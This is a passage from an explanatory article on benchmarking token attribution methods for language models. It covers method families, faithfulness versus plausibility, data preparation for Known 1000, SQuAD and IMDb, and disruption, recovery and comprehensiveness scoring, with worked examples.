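# Benchmarks for feature attribution methods on factual recall, reading comprehension and sentiment tasks

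## What token attribution is and what a benchmark of it tests

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving every part of the input a score. For a language model the parts are tokens, the words and word fragments into which software cuts a text before the model processes it, so the technique is also called token attribution. A high score should mean that the token strongly influenced the output. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods over the past decade, according to a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, and two methods often give different scores for the same prediction. Benchmarks compare the methods by running several on the same texts and model and grading each by a common rule.

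Known 1000 is a collection of 1,000 short factual statements that stop just before the answer. One of them is "Audible.com is owned by". In the copy hosted online by the Bau Lab, a research group, the entry lists "Audible.com" as the subject and "Amazon" as the missing answer. It also includes a language model's continuation of the sentence, "Amazon.com, Inc. or its affiliates." Given such a prompt, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. "Amazon" is the target, the one output that the attribution has to explain.

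*DePass* (Hong, Jiang et al., 2025) defines the task as assigning each token xᵢ in an input x₁, …, xₙ a real number sᵢ, where a higher number means a greater influence on the output ŷ. For the Audible prompt, a method might return 0.6 for "Audible.com", 0.3 for "owned", 0.1 for "by" and 0 for "is" (these numbers are invented). In many methods a score can also be negative, which means the token made the target less likely. A real tokenizer would probably split "Audible.com" into several tokens, each with its own score, but this example treats it as one for simplicity.

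The scores depend on the target token as well as the prompt, so most methods will return different numbers for "Apple" than for "Amazon". They also depend on which quantity represents the target. A language model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each candidate token, and then converts all the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) attribute the logit in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, and they acknowledge that their method misses tokens that work by suppressing rival answers. If "owned" lowers the logits of every word that isn't a company and leaves the logit of "Amazon" unchanged, the probability of "Amazon" rises, but a method that explains only its logit gives "owned" no credit.

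### What the main methods compute

Gradient methods measure how fast the target would rise or fall if the numbers representing a token changed slightly. Each token enters the model as an embedding, a vector that often has thousands of numbers, and the gradient has one value for each of them. A benchmark needs one score per token, so these values have to be combined. Averaging them lets positive and negative values cancel, while taking the length of the gradient vector (the L2 norm) keeps the size but loses the sign. Input×gradient multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds up the products to give one signed score.

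Plain gradients suffer from saturation. Once a model is nearly certain of "Amazon", a slight change to "Audible.com" hardly moves the probability, and the gradient is close to zero for the very word that may have settled the answer. Integrated gradients addresses this by starting from a baseline input, often all zeros, moving in a straight line to the real input, and averaging the gradient along the way:

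$$s_i = (e_i - e'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} f\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here e is the real embeddings, e′ is the baseline, and f is the model's score for the target. The token scores add up to f(e) − f(e′), a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over steps. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) used 100 steps.

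Attention methods use the attention weights that the model already computes. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each position takes in a weighted mix of information from itself and earlier positions, and the attention weights set the mix. The simplest methods take the weights from the last token, "by", to each word of the prompt, either in the last layer alone or averaged across layers. Attention rollout combines the weights through successive layers, so it can count information that reaches "by" from "Audible.com" through "owned". These scores take little extra compute, but they have no sign and don't depend on the target, so they are the same whether the target is "Amazon" or "Apple".

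Relevance propagation starts with the target's score and passes it back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs of each layer by a rule that aims to keep the total constant. Decomposition methods also track each input's share, but often work forward. DePass, the method of Hong and colleagues, splits the model's internal vector at each position into one part per input token and carries the parts through every layer. The dot product of each final part with the output vector for "Amazon" gives that token's share of the logit. The shares add up exactly to the logit because DePass freezes the attention weights and neuron activations at their values from the ordinary run. Because the weights are frozen, "owned" gets no credit for steering attention towards "Audible.com", even if that is the main reason it matters. Jantsch and colleagues propagate the target backward and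 add separate paths for the attention weights and gates, partly to recover this kind of influence.

Perturbation methods change the input and record what happens to the output. Leave-one-out, or occlusion, removes one token at a time:

$$s_i = p(\text{Amazon} \mid x) - p(\text{Amazon} \mid x \text{ without } x_i)$$

This is probably the easiest score to understand, but it can miss words that matter. If a film review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", removing either one may change nothing because the other is enough, so both words score near zero. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging a token's effect over every order in which the tokens could be added to an empty input. Four tokens have 16 subsets, but a 100-token review has more than 10³⁰, so practical versions use a sample. LIME also masks random parts of the input, but it fits a simpler model to the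 original model's outputs and takes the scores from that simpler model.

All of these methods compare the input with some reference, explicitly or implicitly. Deleting "owned" leaves "Audible.com is by", which is ungrammatical. Replacing it with a vector of zeros keeps the other words in position, but a vector of zeros doesn't correspond to a word. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between methods to choices like these and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Integrated gradients scores "Audible.com" using a baseline for the whole prompt, while leave-one-out uses a prompt that lacks only that word, so their scores can differ even when both are calculated correctly.

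### Why there is no answer key

A benchmark for question answering has correct answers to grade against. The equivalent for attribution would be a list of the tokens the model actually used, but nobody has such a list. For example, an entry in Known 1000 gives the subject, the answer and the type of relation between them, but not what a model relied on.

A list of important words made by people would be evidence of how people read the sentence. Most would mark "Audible.com" and perhaps "owned". But if a model's training text was full of websites that Amazon had bought, it might predict "Amazon" from ".com" followed by "owned by", and "Audible" would then matter much less than a reader would guess.

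In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish between the plausibility and faithfulness of explanations. Later work on benchmarks adopted this distinction. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) define plausibility as consistency between an explanation and human expectations, and faithfulness as consistency between the explanation and the model's underlying decision process.

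An attribution can be convincing without being faithful to the model, and vice versa. A program that highlights every proper noun would produce a convincing attribution for the Audible prompt without using the model at all. If the model did depend on ".com", a faithful attribution would look wrong to most readers, but it would be more useful than the convincing one because it would expose a shortcut.

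Plausibility is fairly easy to measure, since people can mark up a text. Faithfulness is harder because, as Ding and Koehn point out, "decision mechanism" has no standard definition and there is no practical way to compare one mechanism with another. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as consistency, which requires the scores to stay the same under changes that don't affect the mechanism. Ding and Koehn swap "The nun bought the son a gift because" for "The woman bought the boy a gift because", with "she" as the next word in both, and expect the same pattern of scores. They also compare a model with a smaller one trained to imitate it. Zaman and Belinkov use translations, reasoning that a multilingual model should depend on matching words in the English and German versions of a sentence.

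The more common stand-in is to remove the tokens with the highest scores and see whether the output changes. Zaman and Belinkov object that text with missing tokens is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training, so the output may change because the input is unusual and not because the missing tokens mattered. They avoid that problem by using translations, but they have to assume that the model handles the two languages alike.

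Every stand-in carries some assumption of this kind, and Jacovi and Goldberg group the evaluations that existed when they wrote around three of them. They also prefer to judge faithfulness by degree rather than call an explanation simply faithful or unfaithful, a standard they think may be unrealistic. Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which mathematical properties one wants an attribution to have. If they are right, a benchmark can't identify the true attribution for "Audible.com is owned by", but it can still settle narrower questions, such as which method best picks out the words whose removal lowers the probability of "Amazon".

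### The parts of a benchmark

Answering even the narrower questions requires fixing a number of details first. The table lists the parts of a removal benchmark and shows how Jantsch and colleagues specify each one in their tests of input attribution on three kinds of text.

| Part | What it fixes | Choice of Jantsch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The texts | Known 1000 (factual prompts), SQuAD v2.0 (questions about a passage), IMDb (film reviews) |
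| Model | The system whose outputs need explaining | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the main comparison, other models in further runs |
| Target | The output to explain | The correct next token |
| Competing methods | The field of comparison | Three gradient methods, three attention methods, DePass, a method called Information Flow Routes, and their own |
| Intervention | What happens to the chosen tokens | Zeros replace their embeddings |
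| Score | How the effect becomes a number | The target's probability without the top tokens (disruption) and with only those tokens (recovery) |
| Random baseline | What a method with no information achieves | A random ranking of the tokens |

The other numbers mean little without the random baseline. In a four-word prompt, blanking out any one word may well lower the probability of "Amazon", so a method is credited only for the drop beyond what a random choice would cause. In a long film review, by contrast, the model may reach the right label with a good part of the text missing, whichever part it is.

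Two benchmarks can share a dataset and still differ in their other parts. Hong and colleagues also use Known 1000, but they join the remaining tokens into a shorter prompt, whereas Jantsch and colleagues leave zeros in the gaps. Hong and colleagues also report the change in probability as a fraction of the original value, so the two studies' numbers can't be compared directly. Both teams ran the comparison to introduce a method of their own, so they had an interest in the outcome when they chose the intervention and the competing methods. This is normal in the field and no sign of bad faith, but it is a reason to examine those choices before looking at the ranking.

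General toolkits keep the parts separate so that users can recombine them. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is a toolkit for text classification with eight attribution methods and three datasets in which people have marked the words that justify each label. It groups its scores under faithfulness, plausibility and complexity. An explanation scores better on complexity if it concentrates on a few tokens, which makes it easier to read but doesn't show that it describes the model accurately.

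### Four questions behind the scores

The word "score" covers several different measurements in this literature, and the Audible prompt is enough to tell them apart.

Most benchmarks on factual prompts, passages and reviews test whether removing the tokens a method ranks highest changes the model's output. For example, if a method ranks "Audible.com" first, researchers blank it out, run the model again and record how much of the probability of "Amazon" is left. This result describes the model's behaviour on the altered prompt, and whether it also holds for the original depends on how the model handles the missing text.

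Other studies measure whether two methods agree. For example, integrated gradients might rank "Audible.com" highest while last-layer attention ranks "by" highest. Ding and Koehn show a real case in which three gradient-based methods give three different patterns of scores for "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", with the same model and the same next word, "are". A disagreement score quantifies such differences without further runs of the model, but it can't show which method is right. Even close agreement is weak evidence that the methods are right, because two methods built on the same gradients can share the same fault.

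A third measurement is the distance between a method's scores and a reference, and it is only as good as the reference. For the Audible prompt, the reference could be the leave-one-out scores, which take four extra runs of the model, each with one word removed. The distance then shows how closely a method that needs less computation reproduces those scores. A method that matches leave-one-out perfectly also fails to detect the influence of words that duplicate each other. "Distance" can also mean the gap between the model's outputs before and after a removal, so readers can interpret a distance score only if they know which two things were compared.

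The remaining option is to check whether a method finds evidence that someone marked in advance. SQuAD records where in the passage the answer begins, and the film reviews in the toolkit of Dhaini and colleagues include phrases that people highlighted as reasons for the label. Plausibility is the degree to which a method's top-ranked words match the words people marked. Researchers can learn something about the model from the same test only if they plant the evidence themselves, so that the model could not have reached the answer without it.

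## Preparing the factual recall, reading comprehension and sentiment data

Researchers built the datasets for all three tasks for purposes other than testing attribution. Known 1000 comes from research on where a model stores facts, SQuAD is a reading test, and the IMDb reviews come from a 2011 project on representing words as vectors. A benchmark of attribution methods usually needs prompts whose next token has one correct value, so researchers rewrite the items and discard those that don't fit. Both steps affect the attribution methods' scores.

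### Known 1000

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for where a model stores a given fact, then tried to change the fact by editing the model there. Their Known 1000 statements need almost no preparation for an attribution benchmark, since each is already a prompt missing only its target. Jantsch and colleagues keep only answers with few tokens. If a tokenizer splits an answer into several tokens, a benchmark that measures one next token tests only the first part of the answer.

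The number in the dataset's name seems to be rounded. Jantsch and colleagues give its size as 1,000 statements, but Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, count 1,208.

Known 1000 prompts don't contain their answers. "Amazon" doesn't appear in "Audible.com is owned by", for example, so the fact has to come from the model's weights, and the prompt only determines which fact is recalled. An attribution can show which words triggered the recall, but not where the model learned the fact. The triggering words are usually the subject and the words that name the relation. In an example from Hong and colleagues, the model completes "The artist lives in Berlin, the capital of" with "Germany", and their method gives "capital" a score of 5.27, "Berlin" 3.48 and "artist" 1.14. Meng and colleagues also found that their edits worked best at the last token of the subject, which is consistent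 with this. However, their result concerns the model's internal state at that token, which already includes information from earlier words.

### SQuAD v2.0

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to the existing SQuAD questions to expose reading systems that guess when a text doesn't contain the answer. Crowdworkers wrote the new questions to look like answerable ones. A strong system of the time scored 86% F1 (a measure of overlap with the reference answer) on the previous version and 66% on the new one.

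Each item has a passage from Wikipedia, a question and, if the question has an answer, the answer's text and starting position. In an invented example, the passage is "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. It served as the entrance to a world's fair, and many artists disliked it." The question is "In what year did the Eiffel Tower open?" and the answer is "1889", which begins at character 27, counting from zero. An unanswerable question about the same passage might be "In what year did the Eiffel Tower close?"

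Turning this into a prompt takes more care than it does with Known 1000. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses prompts that start with an instruction to answer from the provided context, followed by the passage and then the question. A chat model could reply "1889", but it could also begin "The Eiffel Tower opened in". The first token would then be "The", and its probability has little to do with the date. A benchmark with a one-token target needs a prompt that leads straight into the answer, for example by ending with "The year was". *AttriBoT* avoids the problem by measuring the probability of the model's whole response, whatever its wording.

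Their version of SQuAD differs from that of Jantsch and colleagues in several other ways:

| | Jantsch and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions kept | Answerable, with an answer of at most two words | Answerable, with the answer in the first ten paragraphs of the article |
| Sample | All questions that pass the filters | 1,000 at random |
| Text open to removal | The paragraph that supports the answer | Up to ten paragraphs, about 50 sentences on average |
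| Unit removed | A token | A sentence |
| Target | The correct answer token | The response the model generated |

Liu and colleagues limit the text to ten paragraphs because they compare faster methods with exact leave-one-out scores, which take too long to compute on a full article. Ten paragraphs still require much more searching than one. If each paragraph has about five sentences, a random guess finds the answer's sentence one time in five in a single paragraph and one time in fifty in ten paragraphs. A method could do well on one version and badly on the other, although both results would be labeled "SQuAD 2.0".

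Both teams drop the unanswerable questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues added to SQuAD, leaving only the older data. They do this because no span in the passage supports the correct response to an unanswerable question. The model has to detect that the answer is missing, so there is no evidence to take away by removing words. Neither benchmark covers cases where a model declined to answer, or answered when it should have declined, though a user might well want to know why it did so.

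The two-word limit narrows the data further, probably to mostly names, dates and numbers, and excludes any answer that gives a reason in a full clause. Jantsch and colleagues impose it to keep the answer's location unambiguous, so their questions are the ones where an attribution method has the clearest target.

During the test, the benchmark removes tokens only from the supporting paragraph and leaves the rest of the prompt whole. This prevents a broken sentence just before the answer from lowering the answer's probability for reasons unrelated to the evidence. It also means the benchmark never tests the attribution scores of words in the question, although "year" and "open" help to determine the answer.

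### IMDb

The reviews accompany Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*. According to Stanford's dataset page, there are 25,000 "highly polar" reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, along with unlabelled text. Papers with Code's *IMDb Movie Reviews* says that positive reviews gave the film at least 7 out of 10, negative reviews gave it at most 4, and no film has more than 30 reviews. The labelled data therefore excludes reviews with a rating of 5 or 6, which removes many of the cases where the evidence would be hardest to identify.

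Jantsch and colleagues use 500 positive and 500 negative reviews of 200 to 500 characters each, after removing web formatting and extra spaces. One of their examples, labeled positive, is about 290 characters, or 54 words. The reviewer calls the film "pretty good" and "superb" but complains about "weird casting" and a scene that was "cut way too short".

A review has no natural next token, so researchers need a way to get a sentiment label from the model. Jantsch and colleagues prompt a general-purpose chat model. A suitable prompt might contain a question about whether the review is positive or negative, then the review, then "Sentiment:", so that the target is the token "Positive" or "Negative". The model spreads its probability over its entire vocabulary, so if it divides that probability between "Positive", "positive" and "Mixed", the target's probability may start well below one even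 though the model has identified the sentiment correctly.

The alternative is fine-tuning, training the model further on labelled reviews until it outputs just two probabilities that add up to one. The target is cleaner and the wording of the prompt no longer matters, but the explanation now applies to the fine-tuned model. Training on 25,000 film reviews may have taught it shortcuts that the original model didn't use. Scores from the two set-ups also have different baselines. With no review, a fine-tuned classifier has to divide its probability between two labels, while a prompted model could put most of it on some other word.

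Prompted models may also favour one label. Suppose a model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.8 and "Negative" 0.2 when the review is blank. On a sample with 90% positive reviews, the correct label would keep an average probability of 0.74 even with every word removed, so even a perfect attribution method would appear to have found little. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the average is 0.5. Jantsch and colleagues balance their sample to prevent this kind of bias. Balancing doesn't remove the model's preference on individual reviews, however, so examining the positive and negative halves separately is useful.

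### Keeping only the facts a model gets right

Jantsch and colleagues and Ghasemi Madani and colleagues include a Known 1000 statement only if the model completes it correctly. Without this filter, if the model completed the Audible prompt with "Microsoft", the scores for "Amazon" would explain an answer it didn't give. The effect of removing words would also be harder to measure, because a target that starts at a probability of 0.02 can fall by at most 0.02, whereas one that starts at 0.9 can show a large drop.

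The drawback is that every model gets its own test set. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues tested six models, and the number of correct completions out of 1,208 ranged from 661 (55%) for Qwen2-0.5B, the smallest, to 875 (72%) for Llama3-8B. These two models must have at least 328 facts in common (661 + 875 − 1,208) and at most 661. So between about a quarter and more than three-fifths of the facts used for Llama3-8B were not used to test Qwen2-0.5B. The real overlap is probably towards the high end, because well-known facts tend to be easy for every model, but it can't be determined from the totals alone.

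This affects comparisons between models, but not comparisons of attribution methods on one model, because there every method is tested on the same facts. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues chose models of different sizes partly to see how size affects the faithfulness of each method. If integrated gradients scores higher on the larger model, the cause could be the model or the 214 extra facts, which may be more obscure or have a different sentence structure. The same caution applies to Jantsch and colleagues, who use several models ranging from GPT-2 Large to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

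One remedy is to compare models only on the facts that all of them know. This makes the comparison fair, but it shrinks the dataset and favours the easiest facts, so it makes sense to also report results on each model's full set. Keeping only the items a model gets right can remove most of a harder dataset. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also use LongRA, a set of 573 prompts in which the model has to connect two related words some distance apart, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". Their models got between 140 and 209 of these right, so each model's results are based on only 24% to 36% of the items. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model got 209 right, while the 9-billion-parameter version got 148.

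Keeping only the prompts that a model answers correctly also leaves out its mistakes, which people often use attribution to explain. A method that works on correct answers may work on mistakes too, but the dataset provides no evidence of that. The filter also selects partly for phrasing, because it can remove a prompt even when the model has learned the fact. For example, if the model's most likely continuation of "Audible.com is owned by" is "the online retailer Amazon", the next token is "the", and a test that checks only that token counts the answer as wrong.

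### Asking the question without the passage

A SQuAD passage is supposed to supply the answer, but the model may have already learned it in training. For example, nearly any current model can give the year the Eiffel Tower opened without seeing a passage. Blanking out "1889" in the passage may therefore hardly change the probability the model assigns to that answer, and an attribution method that correctly ranked "1889" first would get no credit. The filters that Jantsch and colleagues apply to SQuAD don't exclude such questions, since they concern only whether the passage contains an answer and how long and how clearly marked it is.

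A simple way to check whether the model needs the passage is to ask each question with and without it and record the probability of the correct answer each time. In an invented example, a question about the Eiffel Tower gets 0.97 with the passage and 0.92 without it, while a question about a little-known village bridge gets 0.97 and 0.03. Only the bridge question is a fair test of whether a method can find the evidence in the passage, because the model didn't need the passage to answer the other one. A benchmark can drop questions like the Eiffel Tower one, but it is better to report them separately so that readers can see how much the result depends on them.

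The version of the prompt without the passage should ask the question plainly. If it still includes an instruction to answer from "the provided context", the model may respond that the passage is missing. The probability it assigns to "1889" will then be low, even though it can give the date when asked directly.

In a separate experiment, Hong and colleagues had models complete factual statements from CounterFact, another dataset by Meng and colleagues, with no supporting text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in the main comparison of Jantsch and colleagues, got 60.6% right, and accuracy across six models ranged from 39% to 72%. SQuAD questions often concern finer details of an article, so models may be able to answer a smaller share of them from memory, but that share is unlikely to be negligible.

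The same experiment shows a limit of the check. When Hong and colleagues added false information to the prompt, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 60.6% to 3.3%. The model could evidently answer many of these questions from memory, but it used the false text instead. So a correct answer without the passage doesn't prove that the model ignored the passage when it had one. It may have taken "1889" from the text even though it could have answered without it. The check does show that the passage wasn't necessary, which is enough to make the question a poor one for a benchmark that works by removing words.

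Answering from memory is not a problem for Known 1000, because the dataset tests recall. The corresponding check for film reviews is to blank the whole review and measure how much probability the model still assigns to the correct label, which also shows any bias towards "Positive".

### Evidence in one place and evidence spread out

Jantsch and colleagues call Known 1000 and SQuAD localised, because the prediction depends on a single span, and IMDb distributed, because many words carry the sentiment. They report that several methods do well on the localised datasets, but every method except their own does much worse on IMDb.

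If the model needs the passage, removing "1889" from the Eiffel Tower text removes the answer. The film review has evidence in several places, so removing "superb" still leaves "pretty good" and a sentence in which the writer says he enjoyed himself. A method has to rank all of these near the top before removing them can have much effect on the label. The opposite test, which keeps only the top-ranked words, is easier to pass. The model may well still answer "Positive" if only "superb" remains, so a method needs to find only one of several strong words.

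Reviews also contain evidence against the label. "Weird" and "too short" make "Positive" less likely, so removing them should raise its probability. Attention methods, whose scores have no sign, can't distinguish "weird" from "superb" if the model attends to both equally. This matters less in a SQuAD passage, since most of the words that don't support the answer are irrelevant to it. Jantsch and colleagues show coloured versions of the review above in which their own method separates praise from complaint more sharply than the others. They chose this single example, so it doesn't establish that the method does this in general.

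The division into localised and distributed data is also only approximate. In a factual prompt, the evidence is usually split between the subject and the relation, as with "Berlin" and "capital". A Wikipedia article can give the same date in two places, so that neither sentence is indispensable. This is more likely in the ten paragraphs that Liu and colleagues use than in one. The 500-character limit on IMDb reviews makes their evidence more localised, since a 54-word review has room for only a few expressions of praise, while a full-page review may have dozens. Methods that struggle with the short reviews might do even worse on long ones, but a benchmark with this limit can't test that.

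### Tokens, words or sentences

The last choice is what unit of text to score. Models work with tokens, so most benchmarks rank tokens. Hong and colleagues do this to keep the comparison with other methods fair, although their method can also score whole words.

Ranking fragments of words separately can distort the results. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Audible.com" into "Aud", "ible" and ".com". If only "ible" is removed, the model may still be able to infer the company from "Aud" and ".com", so each fragment can look dispensable even when the whole name is essential. Attention methods may favour the last fragment, because the model's internal state at ".com" already contains information from the two before it. Tokenizers also differ between models, so the top 20% of tokens may cover a whole name in one model and half of it in another.

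Word scores avoid some of this, but researchers have to choose how to combine the fragments' scores. In another invented example, "Aud", "ible" and ".com" score 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15, and "owned" scores 0.30. Adding the fragments gives "Audible.com" 0.60, twice the score of "owned". Averaging them gives 0.20 and taking the maximum gives 0.25, both of which rank it below "owned". Addition suits methods whose scores are meant to sum to the output, but it favours long or unusual words, which tokenizers split into more pieces. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues combine fragments into words for one of their tests, which would make little sense with fragments. In that test, a second language model is given only the highest-scoring half of the words and has to predict the answer.

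Scoring sentences instead of tokens requires far fewer runs of the model. The texts of Liu and colleagues average 1,592 tokens but only about 50 sentences, so leave-one-out takes about 51 runs per question instead of nearly 1,600. Removing a sentence also leaves ordinary grammatical text, which reduces the out-of-distribution problem. However, a sentence score can't show which word in the sentence mattered. This would hardly matter for the Eiffel Tower passage, since a reader who knows the right sentence can find the date. But a four-word prompt from Known 1000 is a single unit, so a sentence score would be uninformative.

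How well coarse scores approximate fine ones depends on how the evidence is arranged. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset whose questions draw on several paragraphs, Liu and colleagues compared the effect of removing a paragraph with the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one by one. The two were almost proportional, with a correlation of 0.97, as one would expect if most paragraphs are irrelevant and the important ones contain a single key sentence. But if three sentences in a film review express the same opinion, each could score near zero, as "superb" and "wonderful" did under leave-one-out, and the sum of the sentence scores would be far too small.

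## Computing disruption and recovery scores

Disruption and recovery test the same ranking of tokens in two ways. Researchers remove the tokens that an attribution method ranked highest and check how much of the target's probability is left. Then they keep only those tokens and check how much of it survives. For one text and one method, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the full text and record the target's probability.
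2. Run the attribution method and sort the tokens from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Remove the top K tokens, run the model again and record the target's probability.
4. Go back to the full text, remove everything except the top K tokens, and record the probability again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other values of K.
6. Plot each set of probabilities against K and take the area under the curve, or simply average them.
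7. Subtract the disruption score (from step 3) from the recovery score (from step 4).

In symbols, let x be the text, y the target, T_K the top K tokens and G the set of cut-offs:

$$\text{dis} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{K\in G}\frac{p(y\mid x\setminus T_K)}{p(y\mid x)} \qquad \text{rec} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{K\in G}\frac{p(y\mid T_K)}{p(y\mid x)} \qquad \text{total} = \text{rec} - \text{dis}$$

Dividing by p(y | x) expresses each result as a share of the original probability. The scores published by Jantsch and colleagues seem to be percentages of this kind, since some of their recovery scores for parts of the model are above 100, and a probability can't exceed 100%. A benchmark then averages the scores over all its texts.

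The calculation uses only the order of the attribution scores. A method that gives the four tokens of the Audible prompt 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, consider this a weakness and propose blanking part of each token's vector in proportion to its score. The calculation also needs a rule for ties. For the prompt "The capital of France is", Hong and colleagues list attention rollout scores that round to 0.13 for all five words, so the ranking depends on later decimals or on how the software orders equal values.

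### A worked example

The probabilities in this example are invented. The model gives "Amazon" a probability of 0.80 after "Audible.com is owned by", and an attribution method ranks the tokens in the order "Audible.com", "owned", "by", "is".

| K | Top-ranked tokens | Probability of "Amazon" without them | Probability with only them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Audible.com | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Audible.com, owned | 0.01 | 0.62 |
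| 3 | Audible.com, owned, by | 0.01 | 0.78 |

The probabilities without the top tokens average 0.0133, which is 1.7% of 0.80, so the disruption score is 1.7. The probabilities with only the top tokens average 0.50, so the recovery score is 62.5. Subtracting the disruption score from the recovery score gives a total of 60.8.

Suppose another method also ranks "Audible.com" first but follows it with "is", "by" and "owned", and that the probability is 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 without its top tokens and 0.10, 0.12 and 0.20 with only those tokens. Disruption hardly changes, at 2.1, because the order of the remaining words makes little difference once the company's name is gone. Recovery falls to 17.5, and the total to 15.4, because the model needs the name and the relation together and the second method ranked "owned" too low.

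### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the direction of each score

The two measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the snippets that support each answer. The team wanted to know whether the snippets that a model offers as its reasons had influenced its output. Following Yu and colleagues (2019), they asked whether the snippets include everything the model needed (comprehensiveness) and whether they are enough by themselves (sufficiency). If r is the snippet:

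$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y\mid x) - p(y\mid x\setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(y\mid x) - p(y\mid r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the snippet is removed, and it should be high if the snippet is the right one. Sufficiency is the drop when only the snippet is kept, so despite its name, it should be low. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels p(y | x) and leaves p(y | r) − p(y | x∖r). Jantsch and colleagues' total is this difference divided by the original probability.

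An attribution method scores every token instead of selecting a snippet, so DeYoung and colleagues had to choose how many top-scoring tokens to count. They first used the average length of the human-marked snippets in each dataset. They also averaged over several cut-offs, following Samek and colleagues (2016), who removed regions of an image in order of importance and tracked the classifier's output. Disruption and recovery scores use the same kind of average.

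The names are easy to misread. In the results tables of Jantsch and colleagues, "dis." means disruption, not disagreement or distance, and a low value is good because it records what remains of the target's probability. Hong and colleagues report the relative drop instead:

$$\Delta p^{(K)} = \left|\frac{p(y\mid x) - p(y\mid \tilde{x}^{(K)})}{p(y\mid x)}\right|$$

where x̃ is the altered prompt. By this formula, the worked example has a comprehensiveness of 98.3% and a sufficiency of 37.5%. Hong and colleagues describe sufficiency in their text as "retained probability" with lower values better, but the formula gives the probability lost. Their appendix confirms this, since it lists a value of 0.0 when the model keeps every token.

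Zhao and Aletras also use the word "sufficiency", but they subtract the drop from 1, so for them a high value is good.

| Score | What the number records | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption (Jantsch and colleagues) | Probability left without the top tokens | Low |
| Recovery (Jantsch and colleagues) | Probability left with only the top tokens | High |
| Comprehensiveness (DeYoung and colleagues, Hong and colleagues) | Probability lost without the top tokens | High |
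| Sufficiency (DeYoung and colleagues, Hong and colleagues) | Probability lost with only the top tokens | Low |
| Sufficiency (Zhao and Aletras) | 1 minus the probability lost with only the top tokens | High |

The formulas also differ when a removal makes the model more confident. Suppose that deleting "weird casting" from a film review raises the probability of "Positive" from 0.80 to 0.90. DeYoung and colleagues would record a comprehensiveness of −0.10, which correctly counts against a method that ranked those words highest. Zhao and Aletras set negative drops to zero. Hong and colleagues take the absolute value of the relative change, so they would record a drop of 12.5% and credit the method for choosing words that lowered the probability of the answer. This probably matters little on Known 1000, where few words lower the probability of the target, but it could distort the comparison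 on film reviews.

### Why a random ranking should total zero

Reversing the ranking in the worked example gives "is", "by", "owned", "Audible.com". Removing "is" leaves "Audible.com", "owned" and "by", for which the table already lists a probability of 0.78. The probability is 0.62 with the top two words removed and 0.10 with the top three removed. Keeping only the top one, two or three words gives probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02. The disruption score is now 62.5, the recovery score is 1.7, and the total is −60.8.

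The sign flips because the two tests use the same altered prompts. Removing the top K of n tokens leaves the bottom n − K, which are the top n − K of the reversed ranking. If D_K and R_K are the probabilities recorded in steps 3 and 4, π is a ranking and π̄ is its reverse, then:

$$D_K(\pi) = R_{n-K}(\bar{\pi})$$

If the cut-offs are symmetric, meaning that n − K is on the list whenever K is, then reversing a ranking swaps its disruption and recovery scores, so the totals of a ranking π and its reverse π̄ sum to zero. A random ordering is equally likely to be π or π̄, so the totals of random orderings average zero for any model and text.

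With lopsided cut-offs, this is no longer true. If the worked example used only K = 1, the original ranking would total 10.0 and its reverse −96.3, for an average of −43.1. DeYoung and colleagues used the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, so their comprehensiveness test never removed more than the top half of a ranking, and their sufficiency test never kept more than the top half. On their film reviews, random rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330, for a total of about −27 points. LIME's seemingly weak total of +9 points on the same data was 37 points better than random.

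DeYoung and colleagues reported comprehensiveness and sufficiency separately, so their asymmetric cut-offs weren't a problem. Small cut-offs also suit their question, because an explanation that needs half the text explains little. A benchmark that combines the two scores into a total should either use symmetric cut-offs or report the random baseline's total alongside the others.

Including K = 100% without K = 0% biases the total in the opposite direction. Hong and colleagues tested K = 10%, 20%, ..., 100% on Known 1000. At 100%, the top tokens are all the tokens, so removing them lowered the target's probability by 99.1% and keeping them left it unchanged. A total computed over this grid would be about 10 points higher for every ranking, including a random one.

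### Rounding and the area under the curve

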